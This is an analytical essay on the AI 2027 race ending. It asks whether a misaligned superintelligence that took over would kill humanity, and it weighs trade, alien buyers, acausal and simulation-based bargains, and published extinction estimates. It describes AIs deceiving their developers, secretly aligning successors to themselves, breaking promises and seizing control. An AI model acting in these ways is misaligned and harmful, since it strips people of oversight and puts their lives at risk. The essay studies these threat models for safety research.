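In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt avoids some of the philosophical questions by counting a scan as survival only if the person accepts it, at least on reflection, and is also fine with what happens afterwards. Consensus-1 asked nobody, so the answer depends on each person's considered view. A transhumanist might be delighted to wake up in a pleasant simulation, but would probably count as dead if woken a thousand times as the subject of an experiment. AI 2027 does mention "study" before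 "revival."

Greenblatt agreed with a reader that a brain scan doesn't save anyone if it is never run, but added that running a few people as software takes so few resources that an AI with any motive to do it probably would.

By his definition, humans go extinct only if the takeover leaves every human dead within 300 years, which for the race ending means by about 2330. A single willing person running as software would be enough to avoid extinction. If one person in a hundred would accept revival on Consensus-1's terms, and it revived them all, about 80 million people would count as alive.

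The human-like creatures don't change the death count, because Greenblatt sets aside human-like beings who aren't really "downstream" of people now living. The creatures' genes may well come from such people, but nothing else about them does. Even if Consensus-1 had made the creatures by altering living humans, those humans would count as dead, because Greenblatt counts turning someone into an extremely different person without their informed consent as a death. One of his examples is an AI that "rewires everyone's brain to be highly approving of it," which he thought unlikely.

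Soares uses the word "death" more bluntly. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he said that every plausible future he could see for humanity under such an AI involved something he would "count pretty squarely" as death. He allowed that people might later return in what he called exotic afterlives, such as aliens restoring them. But he saw no need to qualify his warnings, since most people believe in some kind of afterlife and still tell their friends to avoid lethal dangers. Another commenter didn't count it as killing if an AI froze everyone's brains and revived them later.

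| What Consensus-1 does after 2030 | Greenblatt's definition | Soares's usage |
|---|---|---|
| Never runs the scans | Everyone is dead, and humanity is extinct | Everyone is dead |
| Revives people who are fine with it | Those people are alive, and humanity isn't extinct | Everyone died, and some have an exotic afterlife |
| Revives only people who hate it | Everyone is dead, and humanity is extinct | Everyone died, and some have an exotic afterlife |
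| Makes only human-like creatures | Everyone is dead, and humanity is extinct | Everyone is dead, and the creatures are a facsimile |

Under Greenblatt's definition, whether Consensus-1 killed someone in 2030 can depend on what it does decades later. Doctors treat a stopped heart in much the same way, counting it as death only if they can't restart it. Consensus-1 hasn't tried to revive anyone by 2035, when AI 2027 ends.

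## Whether trade could keep humans alive

Consensus-1 could have kept humans alive without caring about them if it got something in return. Protecting everyone would have set it back by only about a month, but someone would still have had to offer it something worth that delay. Humans are the obvious candidates, and the economic principle of comparative advantage seems to guarantee that they would always have something to sell.

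### Comparative advantage

In 1817 the economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In his piece on sunlight, Yudkowsky explains this result with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hotdogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
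| Time to make 30 of each alone | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Time to get 30 of each with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia is faster at both jobs, but its lead is larger in buns. In the time each country takes to make one hotdog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania 1.5. At any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog, both countries gain when Freedonia trades buns for Sylvania's hotdogs. So Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs, and Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs.

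Consensus-1 could likewise be better than humans at everything and still gain by trading with them. But Ricardo's arithmetic assumes that the Sylvanians keep living in Sylvania. If Freedonia could seize their workshops and install machines that work as fast as its own workers, it would gain 50 hours of Freedonian labour, minus the machines' upkeep. Peaceful trade saves it only one hour. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European conquest of America, where Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land.

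Even if nobody steals anything, trade may not pay humans enough to live on. An AI won't pay more for a job than it would spend doing the job itself. If a machine can do a day's human work with a tenth of the energy that keeps a person alive for a day, then a day's wage buys at most a tenth of what the person needs. The worker gains from the trade but still starves. Yudkowsky makes the same point about horses, whose work isn't always worth the cost of their hay.

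### Ants, drones and scrap metal

In *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023), Katja Grace, a researcher known for her surveys of AI experts, questioned the argument, often made, that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with humans because humans don't trade with ants. Ants could do a lot for people, such as cleaning places that are hard to reach or staying out of the kitchen. She argued that people don't make these deals mainly because they can't explain the terms to an ant. Humans and AIs can talk to each other, so the comparison doesn't hold.

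In 2030, humans were in Consensus-1's way, and it would have wanted them to keep clear. It could have asked them to move, and most of them trusted it, so a failure to communicate can't explain the killing. But talking only makes a deal easier to reach. The AI would still have had to look after people wherever they went, and killing them might have taken less effort.

Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* partly in response to Grace. His claim that an AI would rearrange human atoms into a better trading partner holds even if humans are useful, as long as the AI could make something more useful from them. In a footnote he added that the AI might prefer a drone that doesn't ask for payment. Similarly, if humans could turn a colony of ants into a cleaning robot, they might do so even if the ants could negotiate.

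Grace's argument is therefore most convincing for an AI that can't easily build replacements for people. Agent-5 is in that position in mid-2028, when it offers displaced workers enormous salaries to build its factories because human labour and supplies let the robot economy double in less than the year it would otherwise take. By late 2029 people have little to offer the robots beyond things like old equipment for scrap.

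Selling scrap is a poor way for humans to stay alive because the scrap's value is mostly in the metal. People add only the work of finding it and carrying it to a collection site, which robots could also do. Consensus-1 pays for the metal only because it still acts as though humans own it. Once it is willing to take things without asking, it can take the equipment, the land underneath and the atoms in people's bodies, and it loses almost nothing when the trade stops.

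An AI closer to human ability would have to be more careful, because theft might get it shut down. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its promises, because nobody could punish it for breaking them. They also don't expect AIs to have anything like a human sense of honour. So a bargain made while humans were still powerful might not protect them later.

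### A superintelligence on the human side

In AI 2027, the misaligned AIs bargain with each other rather than with humans. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart design Consensus-1 together in the 2029 deal, so each can check that the new system serves both AIs' interests. Humans take part in the ceremony but cannot check Consensus-1's goals.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds a series of AIs whose reasoning people can read. By 2028 it has Safer-4, which is superintelligent and loyal to the humans who run the project. China's AI, DeepCent-2, is still misaligned and willing to betray its makers, but it has to bargain with an AI that represents people. The Americans give it some resources in deep space in return for its cooperation, and humanity survives.

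Kokotajlo and Lifland say the two sides divide the resources by something closer to a game-theoretic calculation than an ordinary negotiation. They also consider how to stop either side from cheating while the two countries replace their old chips with ones that enforce the agreement. If the countries replace the most important chips first, either side would lose a lot by cheating, even early in the process.

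China's leaders are in roughly the same position as humanity as a whole in the race ending, because the AI that negotiates for them is working for itself. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubt that the White House could warn China's leaders by swearing under a lie detector that DeepCent-2 is disloyal, because Beijing wouldn't trust an American lie detector and the Chinese AIs might sabotage a Chinese one.

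The slowdown ending makes survival by trade look plausible, but only after humans have solved most of the alignment problem. Soares has argued that anyone who could read an AI's mind well enough to trust it to keep a bargain could probably build an AI that needed no bargain. Safer-4 fits this argument well, since OpenBrain had to align it before it could negotiate for anyone. In the race ending, humans could have offered Consensus-1 the depths of space in 2030, but the offer would have given it no reason to spare them because it was going to get that territory anyway.

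### Aliens who might buy humans

If humans can't trade for their own survival, someone else might do it for them. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares agreed that an AI might plausibly store people's brain-states and sell them to aliens. He left this out of the essay because people who ask why an AI would kill everyone usually aren't asking whether aliens would pay to put humans in a zoo.

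The buyers would be alien civilizations that the AI's spacecraft meet long after it has taken over. They could offer territory, matter or knowledge in exchange. To save anything for them, the AI would have to believe that such civilizations exist within its reach and that at least one would want humans. A commenter suggested that aliens might want a human zoo even if the AI doesn't, because there could be a great many alien civilizations and some might care about humans even if the average one doesn't.

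Consensus-1 expects the nearest aliens to be more than fifty million light years away. If they and the AI expanded towards each other at almost the speed of light, it would have to wait about 25 million years to trade with them. A patient AI might accept the delay, but it would find a memory bank much easier to keep for that long than a living population.

The prospect of selling humans to aliens is a better reason to scan people than to spare them, because Consensus-1 could make humans from stored genomes and scans when a buyer turned up. A buyer who wanted humans kept alive continuously would have to offer more and check that this had happened, but by then the AI would control all the evidence about what happened in 2030.

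Soares pointed out that some aliens might buy humans for their own purposes and change them to suit those purposes. He expected few of the bidders to be friendly to humanity.

### Trading with people nobody can contact

A civilization that the AI never meets might also offer it something in return for keeping humans alive. This would be acausal trade, in which parties who can't communicate cooperate by each acting on a prediction of what the other would do.

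The trade would be between two worlds that have no contact with each other. In one, humans build an AI that shares their goals and go on to settle a large part of the universe. In the other, an AI like Consensus-1 takes over. The humans in the first world would like the people in the second to live, and the AI would like more laboratories. The humans work out what sort of AI might have taken over elsewhere and whether it would spare people if it expected laboratories in return. If so, they build laboratories for it in their own world. The AI works out that they would do this and spares its humans. It never sees the laboratories, so the trade appeals to it only if it cares about the total number of laboratories, not just the ones it controls.

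The payment also has to depend on what the AI does. Soares has stressed that an AI has no reason to reward people who would have helped it anyway, and that AIs skilled in this kind of reasoning aren't generous by nature. The successful humans must be able to tell which AIs would spare people, and pay only those.

The price can be worked out in a simplified case. Let w be the share of worlds in which humans succeed, and suppose a misaligned AI wins in all the rest. Let s be the share of their resources that successful humans pay, and c the share that an AI loses by sparing people. An AI that values resources linearly gains from the trade if

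ws > (1 − w)c.

At Ord's rate, a month's delay makes c about 17 parts in a trillion, and a year's delay makes it 200 parts in a trillion. The humans then need at least the following chance of success:

| Share of resources they pay | For a month's delay | For a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| A billionth | 1.6% | 17% |
| A ten-millionth | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 1% | 1 in 600 million | 1 in 50 million |
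| Everything | 1 in 60 billion | 1 in 5 billion |

This trade can therefore motivate even an AI that values resources linearly and doesn't care about humans. Christiano mentioned it in his reply to Soares as one reason an AI might spare people, since humans would give up much more than a billionth of a universe to survive.

Christiano also mentioned evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL, which doesn't require detailed predictions about a particular partner. An agent using ECL treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. If it makes a small concession to their values, that is evidence that they are making concessions to its own. Christiano thought this could lead an AI to care a tiny bit about anything that matters a lot to an evolved civilization. Soares replied that ECL had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he tried to look at it closely.

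### Paying AIs in simulations

David Matolcsi proposed a more concrete way to make the payment in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). He traced the basic idea to a message that Rolf Nelson posted on an online forum in 2007, and Nick Bostrom discussed a version in *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name "anthropic capture". Matolcsi thought that Soares had refuted only weaker forms of the idea.

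In his plan, the descendants of humans who solved alignment again provide the resources for the trade. They use a small part of their universe to simulate societies that are about to build advanced AI. Each simulation has to be good enough to fool a young AI just clever enough to take over its world. When a misaligned AI takes over a simulated world, the simulators watch what it does.

To earn its reward, the AI has to prevent other dangerous AIs, leave the humans alone, and change its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. The simulators then reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms people, or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation before changing its code, the simulators stop it, and the best it can then expect is a server to run on.

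A misaligned AI in the real world doesn't know that it is in the real world. Suppose it thinks there is a probability q that it is in one of these simulations. By sparing people, it gains ten planets if it is simulated and gives up one if it isn't, so sparing them is worthwhile if

10q > 1 − q,

or if q is more than 1 in 11. If the simulators paid a thousand planets, q would only have to be more than about 1 in 1,000.

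Matolcsi acknowledged that a delay might matter more to the AI than the loss of one planet. If expanding aliens 100 million light years away would take whatever the AI was too slow to reach, he estimated that it would lose at most one part in a hundred million of its resources per year of delay, which is fifty times Ord's rate. If such aliens surrounded the AI on all sides, the loss would be about three times as large. He thought enough people would want to save their families for humanity to compensate the AI for this loss. By one calculation in the comments, if everyone alive today received an equal share of the universe, the shares of eighty people would make up for a year's delay.

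Matolcsi wanted to run so many simulations that an AI in this situation would be more likely to be simulated than real. But if an AI only wants the largest total number of planets, the number of simulations doesn't matter by itself. Suppose each successful civilization runs N simulations and pays r planets in each, while each AI in a failed world gives up c planets. The AI gains from a policy of sparing people if

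wNr > (1 − w)c.

This is the earlier condition with Nr as the total payment. A million simulations with a payment of ten planets each are worth the same as one with a payment of ten million planets.

The number of simulations would matter more to an AI that mainly wants to survive, because it might be one of the copies someone could switch off. Matolcsi would ask more of such an AI, guaranteeing its survival only if it handed power to a successor that served humans. If it only left people alone, it would have a 50% chance of surviving, and if it harmed them unnecessarily, at most 25%. This sounds rather like a threat, though he wanted every simulated AI to be better off for having existed.

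Consensus-1 seems like a promising candidate for this trade. Its creators' drives are mostly about research, so the simulators could give it ten planets of laboratories without moral objections, though they might hesitate to provide the creatures in the offices. It is also extremely cautious, and by killing everyone in mid-2030 it risks losing the whole universe if simulators are watching. Matolcsi expected an AI to become more confident that its world was real as it spread through space, because simulating such a large region would take so much effort. Consensus-1 kills people before most of that expansion, when it would probably still be less confident.

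The best time to make the commitment would have been in 2027, when Agent-4 was choosing Agent-5's goals. Agent-4 could have added a rule that protected humans in case they were being simulated, but it did not, and nothing in the race ending suggests that any of its AIs considered the possibility.

### Whether anyone would pay, and whether the AI would listen

Matolcsi listed several ways his plan could fail. An AI might have goals so terrible that nobody could decently offer to advance them in a trade. It might think of so many other possible simulators that it couldn't tell what they wanted. It might also refuse to give up a real planet for hypothetical people in another universe. He thought an AI with that attitude would be less likely to manage a complicated takeover, but admitted that some people who are shrewd in practical politics never take such arguments seriously.

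A commenter pointed out that a misaligned AI could run simulations too. After taking over, it could simulate many young AIs and reward the ones that ignored humans. If AIs usually win, they would have far more resources than the humans who succeed, and could easily run more simulations. The reply was that running more simulations isn't the main difficulty. The AI would also have to offer larger rewards than the humans do. Some humans would give up several planets to save the Earth, but an AI that only wants as many planets as possible wouldn't give up several to save one.

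Others doubted that anyone could commit to paying. Matolcsi wanted to commit now because he feared that, after a million comfortable years, he might no longer want to pay to rescue strangers. One participant compared this to a child's promise to spend all his future wealth on comic books, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi answered that an adult probably would keep a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his wealth on action figures. The participant objected that people today get less and less from each extra dollar, but someone who wants to fill the universe with happy lives might care about every planet, so even a hundred-millionth would be a sacrifice.

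Soares similarly worried that successful humans might prefer to keep all their planets, because he guessed that one large universe full of happy people would be more than twice as good as two half-sized ones. Matolcsi thought this was hard to reconcile with warning parents that AI would kill their children. He said that if a tiny promise could make the children safer, people who opposed making it should admit that the children weren't their main concern. The plan also doesn't need everyone's agreement, since a small group could give up planets from its own share.

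### The disagreement between Soares and Matolcsi

Their longest argument was about how many successful humans would exist to trade with an AI. They used the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Each branch has a weight corresponding to the probability of its outcome. A successful branch with little weight can offer little to an AI that adds up its gains across all branches.

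Soares warned against confusing these weights with ordinary uncertainty. A student who has handed in an exam may think there is a 50% chance that she passed, but that doesn't mean she passed in half of all branches. Similarly, people may be unsure whether humanity will survive even if it survives in nearly every branch from here, or in almost none. Soares suspected that one of these was true, but he didn't know which.

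He gave the example of a doomed world that was 75 quantum coin flips away from success. The successful branches would then have about 2⁻⁷⁵ of the weight, or one part in 4 × 10²². There are only about 2 × 10²¹ reachable stars, so even if the survivors offered all of them, the AI would value the offer at about a twentieth of a star. The successful branches would need much more weight to get a month's delay. According to the last row of the table, the doomed world could be at most about 36 coin flips away from success.

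Matolcsi replied that the people trading for our survival need only belong to a civilization roughly like ours, which could have branched off 200 years ago rather than today. Soares saw a trade-off between recent and older branches. People in recent branches would be almost the same as us and would want to save us, but if we are doomed, nearly all of them are too. People in older branches are more likely to have survived, but they have far more lost civilizations to choose from and less reason to choose ours.

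Matolcsi and Greenblatt argued that 75 coin flips was far too pessimistic. Tiny accidents determine which sperm reaches an egg, so quantum events probably decided whether Soares or a sibling was born. If his existence lowers the risk of an AI takeover by even one in ten billion, the successful branches must have at least roughly that much weight. They asked why he would work on AI safety rather than malaria if he made less difference than that. Even at one in ten billion, though, humans would have to give up about a sixth of everything they owned for a month's delay.

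Soares agreed that 75 coin flips would very likely be enough to save a doomed world if they started fifty years ago, since they could change who was born. He guessed that it would take more than 75 starting from today, but he wasn't sure. He had mainly meant the figure to show how little help people could expect from branches that split off at the last moment, when the robot factories were already rolling towards them.

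He also expected the survivors' offers to face competition. Misaligned AIs in other branches would make offers too, such as turning two of their planets into paperclips if this AI turned one of its own into staples, and the AI might prefer those terms. Some participants hoped that many alien civilizations would form an insurance pool, in which the successful ones used some of their resources to rescue the rest. Soares thought members would have to contribute a lot because civilizations tend to fail for similar reasons. He added that it might be simpler for the pool to run its own copies of the people it wanted to save than to trade with an AI to spare them.

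Soares's most technical objection was that distant humans wouldn't know whom to save. There are vastly more plausible lost civilizations than real ones, so these humans might spend nearly all their resources on AIs that never existed. Soares conceded that this objection was wrong while he and Matolcsi were working out terms for a possible bet to settle the argument. Simulators wouldn't have to guess if they could find real alien societies that were about to build a misaligned AI. Even if they did guess, AIs that couldn't tell real worlds from simulated ones should still accept the trade, because accepting would give them more resources on average.

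Soares still thought the simulations were an unnecessary complication. If a powerful civilization finds a society that is about to be destroyed, it can openly offer to buy the people from the AI. It doesn't have to pretend that the AI's world is the whole universe and reward it afterwards. He therefore saw Matolcsi's plan as selling humans to local aliens. He expected many of those aliens to be acting on a whim rather than honouring an agreement, though he now accepted that the share honouring an agreement wasn't negligible. The people they bought would probably have a strange future, and not necessarily a good one.

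Matolcsi still wanted to run simulations, because an AI that searched the reachable universe and found no friendly aliens would have no one to sell humans to, but might spare them if it thought it could be in a simulation. He would give an AI two planets if it killed everyone and ran their scans, provided the copies were conscious, and ten planets if it left people alone on Earth. If Soares is right about who would buy humans, Consensus-1 may have kept everything it needed for a sale when it stored the scans.

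## Where the authors of AI 2027 hedge

AI 2027 is less certain about its race ending than the story sounds. Many of the doubts it expresses are about the scenario as a whole and have little bearing on whether an AI that had already won would kill people. Two footnotes are more relevant, one about how much Agent-4 cares about humans and the other about whether it would preserve the Earth.

### Doubts about the whole scenario

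The AI Futures Project calls AI 2027 its best guess, but only "one of many possible futures." It compares forecasting superhuman AI to predicting how a third world war would go, except that superhuman AI is even further from anything in the historical record.

The forecast in AI 2027 is firmest up to the end of 2026, because until then it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In 2027 AIs begin to speed up AI research considerably, which makes everything afterwards much harder to predict. During that year, AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at everything. AI 2027 says this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so it might take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

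Kokotajlo and Lifland are also unsure about the route to takeover. They think it very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4 scheming, and they don't know how hard a real company would look for it. They don't expect a misaligned AI to escape from its datacenters, but they say it might, for instance if it had trouble making its successor loyal.

All this affects how likely an AI is to reach Consensus-1's position, and when, much more than what the AI would do there. Someone could move every date by ten years and still expect the factories to reach the last towns. Slower progress might help indirectly, by giving developers more time to notice what their training was producing.

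### How much Agent-4 cares

AI 2027 compares Agent-4's concern for human preferences to most people's concern for insects' preferences. In a footnote to this comparison, Kokotajlo and Lifland call it "quite plausible" that Agent-4 would care about the well-being, rights and preferences of humans "to some extent at least."

This is a large concession, because the race ending depends on Agent-4 caring almost nothing about people. It is also vague, since "quite plausible" could mean a 20% or a 60% chance and the footnote doesn't quantify "some extent". But an AI that would give up even a billionth of its resources to protect people would care enough to spare them.

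Whether people survive also depends on which of the things in the footnote Agent-4 cares about. If it cared only about well-being, it might replace people with happier creatures. If it cared about rights, it would have a reason not to kill anyone, however happy the replacements were. Caring about preferences would probably be enough to protect people too, since nearly everybody alive in 2030 would prefer to stay alive.

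Uncertainty about whether the AIs would preserve humans is part of a wider uncertainty about what AIs will want. The AI 2027 team published a separate forecast of which goals AIs might have and why, and they say the subject needs more research. Nobody can look inside a large neural network and read a list of its drives. Researchers instead have to watch how the AI behaves, run experiments and try to piece together the clues, which Kokotajlo and Lifland compare to psychology.

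Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Kokotajlo in September 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. He distinguished between an AI that cares only about scoring well on its current task and one that works towards long-term goals, and found the second much scarier. He thought the first kind might already exist, but stressed that this was only a hypothesis and that it was hard to tell what AIs want.

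Agent-4 clearly has long-term goals. AI 2027 had left open whether concern for people is among them, and the race ending assumes that it isn't.

### Passing the concern on to Agent-5

Even if the footnote is right that Agent-4 cares a little, that alone wouldn't save anyone, because Consensus-1 decides whether people live. Agent-5 would first have to share that concern.

Agent-5's job is to clear the way for Agent-4's own goals, and if Agent-4 cared about people, their survival would be one of those goals. But Agent-5 might not protect it, depending on exactly what Agent-4 asked for:

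| What Agent-5 has to protect | What it does about humans |
|---|---|
| The Agent-4 collective | Removes them if they are a danger or a nuisance |
| Whatever Agent-4 would want after reflection | Keeps them alive if there is a fair chance that Agent-4 would want them |
| The Agent-4 collective and everyone now alive | Keeps them alive |

AI 2027 reads most naturally as the first version. A slightly caring Agent-4 would have had good reason to choose one of the others, since it was about to give enormous power to an AI much more ruthless than itself.

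The need for secrecy wouldn't have stopped Agent-4 from making an Agent-5 that wanted to keep people alive. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, research into making Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 is so similar to research into making it follow the Spec that most of it happens openly. An AI that wanted to keep people alive would have looked even more like the one OpenBrain had asked for.

Agent-4 might have failed to notice the concern. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare Agent-4 to an adult who has left the religion they were raised in, and Agent-5 to that person's child, raised secular. Such parents often keep some of the old morality, such as kindness to strangers, and their children pick it up by living with them. Instead of learning from Agent-4 this way, Agent-5 gets a new set of principles that Agent-4 designed for its own purposes, so anything Agent-4 hadn't recognized as a value could easily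 be missing.

Agent-5 could also inherit this concern by accident. The same footnotes mention that Agent-4 can try out designs that contain literal copies of itself. If Agent-5 were built this way, it might inherit some of Agent-4's attitude to people from the copies, whatever Agent-5's official aim was.

Agent-5 then changes a great deal before it meets its Chinese counterpart's terms. By mid-2028 it has finished rewiring its own brain, and its copies have lived through about a century of their own history, long enough for new ideologies to form and spread. If keeping people alive were one of its goals, Agent-5 would take care to keep that goal, because an AI that loses a goal is less likely to achieve it. It would not protect a mere habit of treating people well in this way.

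### Two parents for Consensus-1

The deal with China would probably have threatened any concern for human survival less than the design of Agent-5. Agent-5 could have insisted that humans survive, and DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, would have lost only about a month by agreeing. A tiny extra share of space should have been enough to persuade DeepCent-2, unless it wanted people dead or wanted the Earth for itself.

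The AI Futures Project describes two ways to design a shared successor. The new AI can pursue a compromise between the interests of the AIs that create it, or its only job can be to always obey a treaty. A treaty would be safer for people if the AIs cared only weakly about them, because a rule against killing them would still apply when killing them became convenient. The AIs had also promised publicly that Consensus-1 would want everyone to flourish, and people would have survived if the AIs had meant even a small part of that promise.

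China's AI gives humans a second chance. If each AI independently had, say, a 30% chance of caring enough to preserve humans, there would be a 51% chance that at least one did. But the two aren't really independent. Chinese spies steal Agent-2, an ancestor of Agent-4, early in 2027, and DeepCent puts it to work, so DeepCent-2 probably derives much from that model. If OpenBrain's training left Agent-4 with no concern for people, DeepCent's training may well have done the same to DeepCent-2.

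### How the ending would change

Even if Consensus-1 inherited some concern for people, Agent-5 would still deceive OpenBrain, and humans would still lose control around the end of 2027. An AI can want people to live without wanting them to be in charge. The footnote about caring is therefore a reason to doubt that humans would go extinct in AI 2027, but not that they would lose control.

The story would probably start to change in 2029, when Consensus-1 would have to begin limiting the damage to the planet. In their footnote about the Earth, Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that Consensus-1 could preserve the planet if Agent-4 considered it special, and mine Mercury instead. They are explaining why the AI goes into space at all, in a description of 2035, when everyone has been dead for five years, so the footnote isn't a hedge about the killing. But if Agent-4 cared about people, the Earth would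 be special to it because they live there. Together, the two footnotes allow for an ending in which Consensus-1 mines Mercury and leaves people on Earth, alive but powerless.

The chance that humans are preserved depends mostly on Agent-4. If it noticed its concern for people while designing Agent-5, it could have protected them with very little effort, and the later steps would probably have preserved that protection. Otherwise, people would have needed a lucky accident or a kinder DeepCent-2.

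### What Kokotajlo said about the killing

AI 2027 explains the killing in half a sentence, and interviews with its lead author, Kokotajlo, mostly don't give a fuller reason. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat (2025) described AIs that expand their research and construction into space until human beings are "superfluous to their intentions," and asked what happens then. Kokotajlo replied, "And then they kill all the people, all the humans."

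Douthat compared this to exterminating a colony of bunnies that made it slightly harder to grow carrots in the backyard. Kokotajlo said yes, and suggested reading AI 2027 to see what it would look like. The comparison fits the race ending well, because the gardener has nothing against the bunnies and could have built a fence.

Earlier in the interview, Kokotajlo used a milder comparison to explain how an AI could have the wrong goals. A call centre worker seems to want to solve your problem but, depending on how they are paid, may care more about avoiding blame. The comparison describes misalignment well, but it doesn't suggest complete indifference, since most call centre workers would still mind if the caller died.

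Rodriguez began her interview by playing the audio of an 80,000 Hours video about AI 2027. Its narrator, Aric Floyd, says that humanity goes extinct because it is in the way, as chimpanzees were when people killed them off to build Kinshasa. Chimpanzees still live elsewhere, so the comparison explains clearing a site better than it explains extinction. Kokotajlo never gives that reason himself, though a listener could easily attribute the line to him.

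He came closest in two other remarks. He said that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans," but he was talking about rulers, who in the past needed people to fill their armies and run their factories. That remark gives no reason to kill people. He also said that misaligned AIs shouldn't be in charge "because then maybe no humans will get anything." He said only "maybe," and he didn't say that getting nothing would be fatal, though it probably would be in a world full of factories.

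Rodriguez is more definite in her written summary of the episode. She writes that Kokotajlo expects takeover and extinction by default because a superintelligent AI "can better pursue its goals without us." That wording is hers, though he may well agree with it.

Kokotajlo also told Rodriguez there was roughly a 25–30% chance of a good outcome, and warned her not to take the number very seriously. The remaining 70–75% covers more than extinction, because he was also worried about a few people using obedient AIs to rule everyone else, which most people might survive.

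### A later scenario in which people survive

In 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues published another version of the story, in which OpenBrain has two close American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. Its author worked with the AI 2027 team and was a participant in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research. Kokotajlo and Lifland were heavily involved in choosing what happens, and they broadly agree that the events are at least plausible.

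Agent-4 is misaligned in this story too, but the American president has it shut down. Before the shutdown, it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy and forms an alliance with DeepCent's AI, here called Deep-2. It then spreads its weights across the internet, and more than a dozen countries start using it. It can either take over by "killing or fully disempowering all humans" or make a deal. The two AIs put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%, even with access to many countries' weapons.

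Agent-4 and Deep-2 try to provoke a wider war. When that fails, they approach Elara-3, an AI built by Elaris Labs that is loyal to humans. They care little about the Earth and are willing to leave it alone if they can have most of the universe. Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. Humans go on to settle other galaxies.

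This is a hint about the race ending, where it is unclear whether Agent-4 wants the Earth in particular or builds its laboratories there because the planet is nearby. If it has the same attitude in both endings, it could have spared people without giving up anything it especially wanted. The hint is weak because an AI that would probably lose a war has a strong reason to make an attractive offer.

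The 2026 story also has a new AI called Consensus-1, which enforces the deal. Once it is running, Agent-4 and Deep-2 are fairly sure, but not certain, that they have built their shares of space into its goals. If they can't be certain of passing on something they want so much, they could easily fail to pass on a faint concern for people. A mistake could also help people, if part of the public promise to look after everyone ended up in Consensus-1's goals by accident.

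Agent-4 is no kinder in this version, but people survive because Elara-3 is on their side and the misaligned AIs would probably lose an open fight. Neither is true in the race ending. The author also thinks the deal could have broken down, and that the AIs would then have attempted a takeover and started a world war. The author found it hard to say which outcome was more likely, and chose the one where the deal holds largely because it was easier to work out.

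## Estimates of how many people would die after a takeover

AI 2027 doesn't quantify how much Agent-4 might care about people, but other writers have estimated how likely people would be to survive a takeover. Their estimates range from a one in four chance of extinction to near-certain death.

These numbers are judgements, because no AI has taken over the world and there are no past outcomes to count. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says that nobody has a scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. Christiano asked readers to treat his figures as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer the same question with 33% one day and 66% another.

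Most of the numbers are also conditional on a takeover. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that misaligned AIs take over, and a 25% chance that humans go extinct if they do, puts the chance of extinction by this route at 5%. The conditional and overall probabilities are easy to confuse. One reader of Greenblatt's notes had to reread them to find out whether his 25% was conditional, and suggested that he add the condition to his conclusion.

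### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

Greenblatt's 2025 notes for Redwood Research contain the most complete breakdown. He thinks that if misaligned AIs take over, about 50% of people now alive would die in expectation, and the chance of extinction is about 25%. The 50% is an average across possible outcomes, not a prediction that half of humanity would die.

He begins with deaths from industrial expansion. He gives about an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because it cares or because someone offers it something in return. He gives about a 20% chance that such a motive isn't enough, for instance because the AI is impatient or has rivals. The chance that the AI has a motive and that it is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, which he rounds to 70%.

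He thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AI has a large motive, worth more than a thousandth of its resources, which would usually be enough even where a small one would not. So he lowers the 20% to 15%, which makes the result 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72. He also allows for AIs that might not want to expand quickly, and ends with a 25% chance that expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

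He doesn't explain how he gets from 25% to 15%. The 15% may come from his view that everyone would die if all-powerful AIs had no motive to keep humans alive, since his figures leave a 15% chance that they would have no such motive. The other 10% would then be cases where the AI has some motive but acts on it too weakly to save most people.

He then adds two other causes of death:

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Other deaths |
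|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A further 10% chance that a high fraction die |
| An active wish to kill or alter people | 4% | A further 4% chance that many die |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average, counting the cases where everyone does |

The extinction column adds up to 24%. This slightly overcounts, because two causes could each be enough to cause extinction in the same world. If the causes are independent, the total is 1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95), or about 22%. The difference of two percentage points is too small to matter when the guesses are this rough.

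To reach the 50%, Greenblatt estimates that about 35% of people die on average when humans don't go extinct. Adding the 25% chance of extinction to 35% of the remaining 75% gives 51%. He doesn't explain how he got the 35%, but his other figures give roughly the same number. In worlds where each cause stops short of extinction, expansion kills about 16% of people on average, the takeover about 21%, and active wishes perhaps 3%. If the causes are independent, about 64% of people survive all three (0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97), so about 36% die.

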